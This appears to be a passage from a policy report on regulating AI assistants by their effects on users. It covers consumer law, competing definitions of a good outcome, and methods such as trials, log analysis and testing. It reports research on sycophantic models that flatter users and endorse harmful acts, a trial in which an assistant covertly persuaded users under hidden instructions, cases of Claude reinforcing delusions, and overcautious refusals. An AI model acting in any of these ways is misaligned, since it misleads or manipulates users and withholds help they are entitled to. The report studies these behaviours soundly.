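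The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces these laws. In March 2026 it published guidance with practical steps for businesses that deploy AI agents, according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026). When Meta launched Muse, the CMA (2026) said that the same rules apply to personal agents as to any other product. Companies must treat people fairly and act in good faith, and the information they give consumers at sign-up and during use must be clear and complete.

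These duties are most effective when the problem is how a company presents its assistant. If the chatbot's owner advertised it as a pension expert, or hid the fee it received from the bank whose pension the chatbot recommended, the CMA would have a strong case. The case would be harder if the chatbot carried clear warnings and was simply wrong, even though the man would lose the same £750 a year. A subscriber might argue that the company failed to use reasonable care, but a user of the free version has a weaker claim.

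General consumer law also lacks much of what makes the Consumer Duty outcome-based. It has no general requirement for the chatbot's owner to define a good result for people with pensions, monitor whether they get it and report to its board each year, so the owner could comply without finding out that its users were giving up guarantees.

Enforcement has been stronger since April 2025, when the CMA gained the power to decide, without going to court, that a company has broken consumer law and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA has opened 20 investigations in all and that, between April and October 2026, it imposed fines of over £11.8 million and ordered redress of over £2.3 million. But the CMA chooses cases that affect many consumers and does not settle individual disputes, so it does not replace the ombudsman.

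Mills suggests giving the FCA direct powers under the 2024 Act to act against unfair practices by companies outside its perimeter. The FCA would bring financial expertise to enforcing the general law, but the Consumer Duty would still not apply to those companies. Companies could also have to deal with more regulators. Lewis Silkin notes that a single retail assistant could already concern all four members of the DRCF, because they also cover data protection and online safety.

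### The European Union and the United States

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the distortion leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

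The ban applies to general-purpose chatbots as well as banks, and it takes harm to the user into account, but it requires manipulation or exploitation. An assistant that invented a deadline to rush the man into a transfer might break it, whereas one that only failed to ask about guarantees would not. The European Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act, and its 2025 consultation covered manipulative interface design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. The act could cover more of the ways assistants push people towards a purchase, but it would not necessarily address bad advice given in good faith.

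In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC brought a deception case against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". According to the agency, the company had not tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The case was about what the company had promised, so a company that promised less might have avoided it.

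The unfairness test is closer to an outcome standard because it begins with the injury. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The owner of a general-purpose chatbot would probably argue that the man could have avoided his loss by calling his old pension provider. That argument would be stronger the more clearly the chatbot had told him to call. Some states also have narrower laws, such as California's law on companion chatbots.

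Some American proposals would add a duty of loyalty. Senator Warner's office (2026) has drafted a bill under which an agent with access to a user's email, shopping accounts and credit cards would have to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) recommends a similar duty for companies whose agents serve consumers, particularly in finance and healthcare, and argues that no current rule requires them to disclose conflicts of interest. That is only partly true in the UK, where authorised advisers must already manage and disclose conflicts, and a hidden commission may break general consumer law. A duty of loyalty would help the man if the bank had paid for the recommendation. If the assistant was merely careless, he would need a duty that covered the quality of its advice.

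## What would count as a good outcome from an AI assistant?

A duty that covered the quality of an assistant's answers would need a definition of a good result. The pension example is easy to judge because losing £750 a year is a bad result under almost any definition, but many other requests are harder.

Financial rules can rely on a product's purpose, such as keeping a saver's money safe and earning interest. A general-purpose assistant has no single purpose, and its target market is nearly everyone. People may want it to write an essay, keep them company for an evening or explain a blood test.

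A user's goals can also conflict. For example, a student may want an essay by the morning and a good degree by the summer. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to balance a user's immediate desires, final goals, right to make their own decisions and long-term wellbeing.

Goals change too, and the assistant may be one of the causes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while interacting with an AI system, instead of merely revealing them. For example, months of daily conversation with an assistant might well change what a lonely person wants from friends. Savings accounts rarely have this kind of effect on what savers want from money.

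### Four definitions and four users

A regulator could count an outcome as good if it satisfies the user, achieves the user's stated goal, is one the user would endorse on reflection, or improves the user's welfare. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares targets for AI systems in general, some of which roughly match these criteria.

For most requests, all four definitions give the same verdict. Someone who wants a recipe in grams instead of cups will be satisfied with a correct conversion, and nothing in it will trouble them later. The definitions come apart for users like these:

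- A student has a history essay due tomorrow and asks the assistant to write it.
- A widower talks to the assistant for four hours a day.
- A patient has found a lump in her neck and wants to hear that it is harmless.
- An investor has decided to put his £40,000 of savings into one small mining company and asks how to buy the shares.

| | Satisfaction | Stated goal | Reflection | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
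| Student | She likes the essay | She has an essay to hand in | She is still glad, knowing what she missed, that she did not write it | She gains more than she loses in learning |
| Widower | He enjoys the conversations | Unclear, as he only wants to talk | He thinks the hours were well spent | He is less lonely and keeps his human ties |
| Patient | She feels calmer | She hears that the lump is harmless | She is glad of the answer once she knows the risks | She gets the right care in time |
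| Investor | He is pleased with the help | He owns the shares | He accepts the bet with the odds in front of him | His finances are more secure |

### Satisfaction and the sycophancy experiments

Satisfaction is the easiest of the four to measure, and developers already train models on something close to it by asking people which of two answers they prefer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that this method treats all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

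The main evidence against relying on satisfaction comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users, flatter them or validate their actions too readily. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it was sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how common sycophancy is and then tested its effects.

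The researchers first tested 11 models on three sets of text. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, and the paper's chart suggests this means percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with 51% of them. The third set described potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

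Three experiments with 2,405 people in the US then tested how such answers affect people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants had an eight-round conversation with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

After the live conversations, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the others and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas, where belief in being right rose by 62% and 43%, and willingness to make repairs fell by 28% and 21%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50%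 of those who had received the sycophantic one.

People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic answers, rating them 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system lowered their opinion of it but did not weaken its influence on their judgement. A detailed rule requiring assistants to identify themselves as AI would therefore do little about this problem.

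The experiments are limited evidence about users' interests. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that endorsed people's actions with one that disapproved of them, so the results don't show whether the sycophantic version is worse than no AI at all. In the live experiment, nobody established who had been at fault, and some of the people who felt more justified may have been right. Much of the harm from a missing apology also falls on the other person rather than the user. In the imagined dilemmas, fault was clear, at least by the forum's standards, and there too people gave higher ratings to the answer that misjudged their behaviour.

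In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots before choosing one. A majority (54.6%) chose the sycophantic chatbot over a neutral one and one that challenged them. These people were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

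Defenders of user satisfaction as a measure can point to a less worrying result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to divide an investment portfolio, and asked which way they were leaning. Only some then consulted a chatbot, which offered 63% more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, chatbot users who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than their counterparts without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected AI to push people further apart.

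A deliberately more sycophantic version had a weaker effect of this kind, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. This is plausible for choices about money, but flattery about one's own conduct in a quarrel is probably harder to discount. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also finds that people favour validating answers only slightly on average, and often in cases where agreement is appropriate.

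Some users value the validation for its own sake. The widower, for example, might reasonably say that he gets enough criticism elsewhere. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a 2026 analysis of user discussions about ChatGPT, classed about 10% of them as positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 9% as seriously concerned. Some of the positive users compared the behaviour to a technique in psychotherapy.

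User satisfaction has some use as a measure of good outcomes, since an angry user often has a good reason to be angry. But it is a poor measure when users cannot judge an answer when they receive it. For example, a patient will be pleased to hear that her lump is harmless, whether or not that is true.

### Achieving the stated goal

Judging an assistant by whether it met the user's stated goal treats users as adults who set their own standards. This test is also fairly easy to apply, because a supervisor can compare the request with the result. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, calls the assistant a tool and aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible.

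On this view, the student should get her essay. She may be a nurse taking a compulsory history course unrelated to her work, and the assistant is in no position to know better. If the essay breaks her university's rules, the university can deal with it.

This definition works badly for the patient. Her stated goal is to hear that the lump is harmless, and an assistant can achieve that by saying so without any grounds. The widower has not stated a goal. Gabriel illustrates the danger of following instructions literally with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. He adds that even a clearly expressed intention may be misinformed. The investor might want the shares because he needs £80,000 for a house next year, in which case buying them is likely to defeat that purpose.

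The obvious answer is that a good assistant interprets requests sensibly. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should try to understand the user's goals, clarify uncertain details and give critical feedback when appropriate, while leaving decisions to the user. This approach suits the investor well. The assistant could ask when he needs the money, explain that he could lose all of it, and tell him how to buy the shares. The Consumer Duty similarly leaves the decision to a saver who understands that her rate has fallen and insists on staying.

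However, the more an assistant looks for the goal behind a request, the less the definition of a good outcome depends on what the user stated. Two deployers could infer different goals from the same conversation, and each could choose the goal that its assistant had met.

### Endorsement on reflection

Under a definition based on reflection, an outcome is good if users would approve of it after considering it calmly and with knowledge of the relevant facts. Askell and Carlsmith apply this test to dependence on an assistant. They accept reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection", such as when someone asks for a piece of code without wanting to learn how to write it.

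This definition can distinguish between two students who make the same request. The nurse would probably be content never to have written an essay about the Corn Laws. A student who hopes to become a historian would probably regret it, because she needs the practice. Getting the essay from the assistant is a bad outcome for her by her own values, so the definition is less open to the objection that somebody else is deciding how she should live.

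However, nobody can observe this reflection. A company could ask users later, but their answers would partly reflect luck. Suppose the mining shares have a 30% chance of tripling in value and a 70% chance of becoming worthless. On average, the investor's £40,000 would turn into £36,000, so it is a poor bet. If 100 people made this bet after identical conversations, about 30 would thank the assistant a year later and about 70 would blame it. A fair test has to be based on whether these investors would have accepted the bet at the time if they had understood the odds.

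Information doesn't prevent every bad choice either. Gabriel notes that, on David Hume's account of reason, a rational and fully informed person can still want something that harms them. The investor may know the exact odds and enjoy the gamble. Defenders of this definition can accept that result, since a choice he makes knowing the odds is his own.

A widower's case is harder to judge. After six months of conversation with an endlessly patient assistant, he may find his old friends tiresome and be sincerely glad to have replaced them with it, though the man he was at the start might have been appalled. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that preferences can be "adaptive", meaning that people come to want what their circumstances offer. The company could partly address this by asking him early on what he wants from the assistant, and whether he would like a reminder if the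 conversations start to replace visits. It could then check the result against a standard he set before the assistant had much influence on him.

### Improving the user's welfare

Under the remaining definition, an outcome is good if it makes the user's life go better, whatever the user thinks about it. Gabriel argues that people disagree less about welfare than one might expect, because most accounts of it include goods such as health, security, education, autonomy and relationships.

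For a patient with a lump, a good outcome is that she has it examined if it needs examining, and doesn't spend weeks in terror if it doesn't. An assistant can pursue both by telling her honestly how common harmless lumps are and which signs mean she should see a doctor.

For the widower, two of the goods on the list may conflict. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with other people. This small average effect is weak evidence about a man who would otherwise sit in silence, for whom four hours of conversation might be a large improvement. Somebody has to decide how to weigh a pleasant evening against a possible loss of friendships next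 year.

Like the other three definitions, welfare doesn't cover effects on other people. If the student gets away with handing in the assistant's essay, she may gain at the expense of classmates who wrote their own. Gabriel observes that something can be in a person's interest without that person being entitled to it. The Consumer Duty has the same gap, since it protects a firm's customers but not other people they might harm, though a customer has fewer ways to harm others with a savings account than with an AI assistant.

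### Paternalism and the cost of caution

The usual objection to a welfare standard is that it is paternalistic. A company that steers the investor away from the shares for his own good, when he did not ask it to, replaces his judgement with its own. The number of users makes this worse, because one company's view of a good life could shape the answers that hundreds of millions of people receive.

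A defender can reply that autonomy is part of welfare, so an assistant that overrides people's choices makes their lives worse in that respect. How the assistant intervenes also matters. Warning the investor that he could lose everything seems to be ordinary good advice, since he can still buy the shares. It is paternalistic, however, to refuse to explain how share dealing works, or to make him read through a lecture to find the answer, because that limits what he can do.

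An overcautious assistant also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. Askell and Carlsmith list examples, including refusing a reasonable request because of an unlikely harm, giving a diluted answer without saying so, and answering medical, legal or financial questions badly out of caution. They regard these risks as "just as real" as the risk of doing harm. They give no figures, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in an assistant that people find useful, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

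A supervisor could miss the harm caused by blocking questions, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about a lump. Its answers lead 600 of them to see a doctor when they would otherwise have waited, but wrongly reassure 10 who have a serious illness. The deployer then blocks all questions about symptoms, which prevents the 10 harmful answers and makes its safety record look perfect. But if 3% of the 600 also had a serious illness, and none of them now sees a doctor in time, the block has delayed 18 diagnoses.

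The example assumes that people act on what an assistant tells them, and there is some evidence that they do. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. An outcome standard for assistants therefore has to count the people an assistant turned away as well as those it misled.

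### A floor of foreseeable harms

A regulator could avoid most of these disputes by defining only the outcomes that companies must prevent. People who disagree about whether the student should get her essay can agree that an assistant should not tell someone with signs of a stroke to go to bed. Gabriel makes a related distinction between minimalist aims for AI, which avoid unsafe results, and maximalist aims, which seek the best ones. The Consumer Duty already contains a minimalist rule, the requirement to avoid causing foreseeable harm.

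A harm floor is less paternalistic because it leaves users free to pursue any goal that does not breach it, and it is easier for a small deployer to understand. But a company can comply by having its assistant refuse difficult questions. Gabriel writes that an AI system could be safe and reliable but "still a long way from what is best".

The FCA's rule partly addresses this problem because it covers harm that a firm causes by failing to act. A regulator could likewise treat some refusals by assistants as harms, such as turning away a person in crisis without telling them where to find help. It would be much harder to extend this to every unhelpful answer, because an assistant that declines to discuss the mining shares has disappointed the investor but hardly harmed him.

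### One definition or several

A good outcome is hard to define largely because people look for one definition that fits every use. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, rather than just satisfy its user's preferences. A regulator could apply this idea by setting outcomes for each domain.

| Domain | Harm to prevent | Good outcome | Standards to draw on |
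|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Users take on borrowing or investments that they cannot afford and do not understand | Users end up with products that suit their needs | Suitability rules and the Consumer Duty |
| Health | Users with danger signs delay getting care because of the assistant | Users understand their options and get the right care in time | Clinical guidelines and professional ethics |
| Companionship | The assistant encourages isolation or self-harm | Users feel supported and keep other sources of support | Few that are settled |

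The right mix of the four definitions differs by domain. In finance, reflection matters a great deal because an informed choice can justify a risky result. Welfare should carry more weight in health, because a patient who finds a lump cannot judge for herself whether it is dangerous. Companionship is the hardest case, since no profession has a long history of debating how an artificial companion should treat its user. A regulator that wrote a detailed definition today would mostly be guessing.

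Domains also overlap. If the widower tells his companion app that he is thinking of buying the mining shares, the app becomes a source of financial information. Like the FCA's perimeter, the stricter standard would have to depend on what the product does, not what its owner calls it, so the deployer would need a reliable way to recognise the subject of a conversation.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* would hold general-purpose assistants to the ideal of a good assistant. That ideal covers uses that no domain's standards cover, but people have a much clearer idea of what makes a good financial adviser than of what makes a good assistant. It is more workable to set a minimum standard of protection from harm for all uses, and to require fuller outcomes in domains where regulators and professions have already worked out what good service is. Finance is the natural place to start. Only the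 minimum standard would apply to the student, and whether she may hand in the essay would remain a matter for her and her university.

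## How can an assistant's effect on its users be measured?

A minimum standard of protection from harm is useful only if someone can tell whether an assistant meets it. That requires comparing what happened to users with what would have happened if they had used a better assistant, or none, which nobody can observe. A widower who talks to an assistant for four hours a day may be lonely because of it, or he may talk to it because he is lonely, and his conversations could look much the same either way.

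Some methods give good evidence of whether an assistant caused a change in its users but cover few people for a short time, while others cover millions of conversations but give little evidence of cause.

### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to groups that use different assistants or no assistant. If the groups are large enough, they start out alike on average, so a later difference between them is probably due to the assistant.

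*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any topic). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

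People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and had less contact with other people. The widower seems to fit this pattern, but the trial cannot show that the chatbot was responsible, because participants chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone who became lonelier in the second week for some other reason might then have talked to the chatbot more.

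Overall, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every group had a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

Random assignment gives better evidence about the differences between conditions, which were small. For a given amount of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. This comparison is still imperfect because the expressive voice led people to talk for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore an unusually keen user, and may have differed in other ways from a typical user of the expressive voice who talked for that long.

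### A trial of covert persuasion

A trial can also mislead by creating a situation that is rare in ordinary use. In most experiments on political persuasion by AI, researchers pay people to discuss an assigned topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics.

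Researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and other common features, and gave registered voters in three US states four weeks to get used to it. They then divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for eight weeks. One group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

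Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points of support, respectively.

One reason for the gap is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added an economics story to the assistant's daily news and suggested economic topics on its home page. Even then, 40% of the group never saw a mention. To estimate the effect on people who did receive the argument, the researchers divided the average effect by the 51-percentage-point difference in exposure that the hidden instructions made:

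0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity does not fully explain the difference. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

A determined company might have a larger effect than Velez and colleagues did. They kept their instructions to the model restrained to avoid suspicion, did not train it to persuade, and had told participants that they might encounter persuasive material. But they also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, both of which should have made persuasion easier. A regulator that relied only on the open conversation would have overestimated the effect of this kind of covert persuasion about tenfold.

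Neither trial was large enough to study rare harms. If an assistant doubled the rate of some serious harm from 1 to 2 in every 1,000 users, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. A company with millions of users could run a trial of that size by giving a new safeguard to half of them first, but it could not ethically assign people to a version it believed to be dangerous.

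### Reading logs without exposing users

Conversation logs, the records of what users and assistants write to each other, show how people behave when no researcher has given them a task. They also contain people's debts, illnesses and quarrels. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic uses to find patterns in its logs without having staff read the conversations. Suppose the widower's conversations are in the sample. Clio would process them as follows:

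1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what its topic is, and leaves out private information. A long exchange about the widower's late wife might become "seeks company after a bereavement".
2. Clio converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm then groups the ones that are close together.
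3. Clio discards any group that comes from too few conversations or too few accounts. However often the widower talks to the assistant, he cannot form a group by himself.
4. A model looks at examples from each remaining group and writes a title and a summary, again without private information.
5. Another check removes any summary that still contains private information. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, a model grades each one from 1, for direct identifiers such as names, to 5, for general details only.
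6. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst could start with "emotional support" and find a smaller group about bereavement within it.

The analyst sees how large each group is and how it differs from others, for example in language or conversation length. When Anthropic investigates misuse, it does not apply the minimum group size or the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

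Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio reconstructed the topics with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, no private information reached the final summaries. Clio's privacy is not mathematically guaranteed, though, because it depends on models following their instructions. Running it on 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $48.81, so a large deployer could not reasonably blame cost for knowing nothing about how people used its assistant.

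The minimum group size hides rare events as well as identities, which is a drawback for a supervisor. Clio also cannot prove that a harm is absent, and it covers only what people type. If a patient asks about a lump and then cancels her doctor's appointment, the log usually won't include the cancellation.

### Potential and actual disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio's methods to look for a harm it calls disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A user is disempowered if an assistant leads them towards false beliefs, moral judgements that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. In some conversations, for example, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others it wrote every message in a courtship, and the user appeared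 to send them unchanged.

A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". It found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. If an assistant held 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 would fall into this category at that rate. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

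These figures measure potential harm because a log rarely shows what a user came to believe or do. The researchers also looked for evidence of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell Claude, and most of the users who had adopted false beliefs showed no sign of doubting them. The rates also do not measure Claude's causal effect, since some of these people might have held the same beliefs without it.

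The accuracy of the ratings is also less certain than it appears. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels. A model that rated severe cases as moderate would pass this test and still undercount severe cases.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, which fits the sycophancy experiments. In the same feedback data, potential disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any particular model, since the kinds of people who sent feedback may have changed as well.

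### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

Any attempt to count a rare harm in logs depends heavily on false alarms. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning it catches 90% of the cases in which a harm is present, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the harm is present in 0.15% of cases, then among 100,000 cases:

- 150 involve the harm, and the detector flags 135 of them.
- 99,850 do not involve it, and the detector flags about 999 of them.

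Only 135 of the 1,134 flags, about 12%, are correct. The detector is fairly accurate, but there are so many harmless cases that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

The 0.15% figure is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress. The last two columns of the table show the invented detector applied to these estimates.

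| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Correct flags, checking users | Correct flags, checking messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 6% | 1% |
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 12% | 4% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 12% | 3% |

The estimates for users are higher than those for messages because a person who sends 200 messages, one of them about suicide, counts fully as a user in distress, while only one of her messages counts. For suicide, the estimate for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the estimate for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. An outcome standard would have to specify which estimate companies must report, or a company could report the smaller one.

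OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates with these estimates, but it warns that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, and that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably. The invented detector, for example, flags 1.13% of cases, more than seven times the true rate. The company can correct for this if it knows the detector's false alarm rate. But if it believed that rate was 0.9% when it was really 1%, it would estimate that 0.26% of cases involved the harm instead of 0.15%. Reported harm could therefore rise or fall by a large proportion between two reports when nothing had changed for users.

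Having people check the 1,134 flagged cases would help, and would be much easier than having them read all 100,000. Reviewers would still miss the 15 cases the detector did not flag, and they would not always agree. Clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

These estimates also do not show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many users were probably in distress before they opened it, and some may have felt better afterwards. A company can more reasonably be held responsible for its assistant's replies than for its users' distress. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%, but it used its own definition of a satisfactory reply.

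### Testing from outside

Outsiders who cannot see a company's logs can test its assistant by asking it questions. For example, Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reports that a study conducted before the 2026 US midterm elections found nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated.

Voting logistics suit this method because a tester can look up the right answer. The tester would find it much harder to write an answer key for an investor who wants to put his savings into one mining company.

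Testers also have to choose between testing a model through a developer interface and testing it through a consumer app. A developer interface lets other companies' software send questions to the model, which makes it easy to run thousands of tests. But a consumer app can add instructions, web searches and warnings, so the same model may answer differently there. A supervisor could avoid arguments about the difference by testing the product that consumers use.

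The result also depends on what a study counts. An answer can be incomplete without being wrong, so counting only wrong answers might have produced a rate below one third. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), which tested six models, notes that election rules differ between states, and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. The testers' answer key can therefore go out of date too.

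Results can vary with the model behind a product. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a study for *The New York Times* in which Google's AI summaries often referred to sources that did not support them. The error rate ranged from 37% to 56%, depending on which model produced the summaries, although users would have seen the same product.

Tests of this kind measure the quality of answers, but they cannot show whether anybody missed a registration deadline, because some voters check what a chatbot tells them and others have already registered.

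### How many tests are enough?

An assistant that passes every test may still fail occasionally in use. Suppose it fails in a proportion *p* of conversations. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that failures are rarer than *p*, a tester needs enough tests to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of *p*, the solution is approximately *p* = 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. To show that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the tester needs about 47,000 tests in total to support the same claim.

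An assistant with 100 million daily conversations could fail nearly 10,000 times a day even if its failure rate is just under 1 in 10,000. Estimating that rate from tests also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Asking 300 questions 100 times each is not equivalent to 30,000 independent tests, because it cannot reveal failures on questions the tester never thought of. The tester must also recognise every failure, and must repeat the tests when the deployer changes the model.

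### Simulated users

Few testers can pay people to hold 30,000 conversations, so a tester may use another AI model to play the user. The model could play a patient who mentions a lump only in her fourth message, or who insists that it is harmless, and the tester could repeat the conversation with small changes. No real patient is at risk if the assistant answers badly.

Developers also test models on collections of difficult conversations. On one of OpenAI's collections, about severe mental health symptoms, its automated graders judged 8% of the updated model's replies unacceptable, down from 73%, a reduction of 89%. In difficult mental health conversations with real users, the estimated reduction was 65%. Both results suggest an improvement, but the test would have been a poor guide to its size. OpenAI chooses the test conversations because they are likely to produce bad replies, and warns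 that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

The persuasion trial is a rare test of how well a simulation predicts effects on people. Before the covert persuasion began, Velez and colleagues replayed participants' earlier conversations with the hidden instructions added, and counted how often the assistant would have argued about basic income. The replays predicted its behaviour quite well. The third of participants with the most predicted openings for persuasion later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not move any further. A simulation can predict what an assistant will say, but measuring its effect on someone's opinions, savings or friendships requires studying people.

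### Surveys

Surveys let researchers reach people whose conversations they cannot see and ask about their lives offline. The UK government's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 UK adults around the time of the 2024 general election. It found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used chatbots for political information.

Logs can give a very different impression of an activity than a survey does. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. The analysis and the survey cover different countries, years and products, but their results would be compatible even without those differences. If a third of users each ask about an election once among hundreds of other conversations, the activity will look common in the survey and rare in the logs.

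Surveys are weaker at detecting harm, because people may not know they have been harmed. The man who gave up his pension guarantee might report that the assistant was very helpful. Asking whether he checked for guarantees before moving the pension would reveal more than asking whether he was satisfied. Repeated surveys can also track changes in things people can report fairly well, such as how often they see friends, but without a comparison group the cause of a change remains unclear.

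### From bad answers to harm

When no trial is available, a supervisor could combine evidence from several methods. Suppose logs show that a million people a month ask an assistant about a lump, and tests show that it wrongly reassures 1% of them. A follow-up survey suggests that 40% of those people put off a visit to the doctor because of the answer, and medical records suggest that 3% have a serious illness. The estimated harm is:

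1,000,000 × 1% × 40% × 3% = 120 delayed diagnoses a month

The 40% is the weakest number because it depends on what people would have done without the answer. If the true figure is 10%, the estimate falls to 30. The calculation also leaves out the people whom the assistant persuaded to see a doctor sooner. The estimate could justify an investigation or a proper trial of a new safeguard, but it would be weak proof that the assistant did more harm than good.

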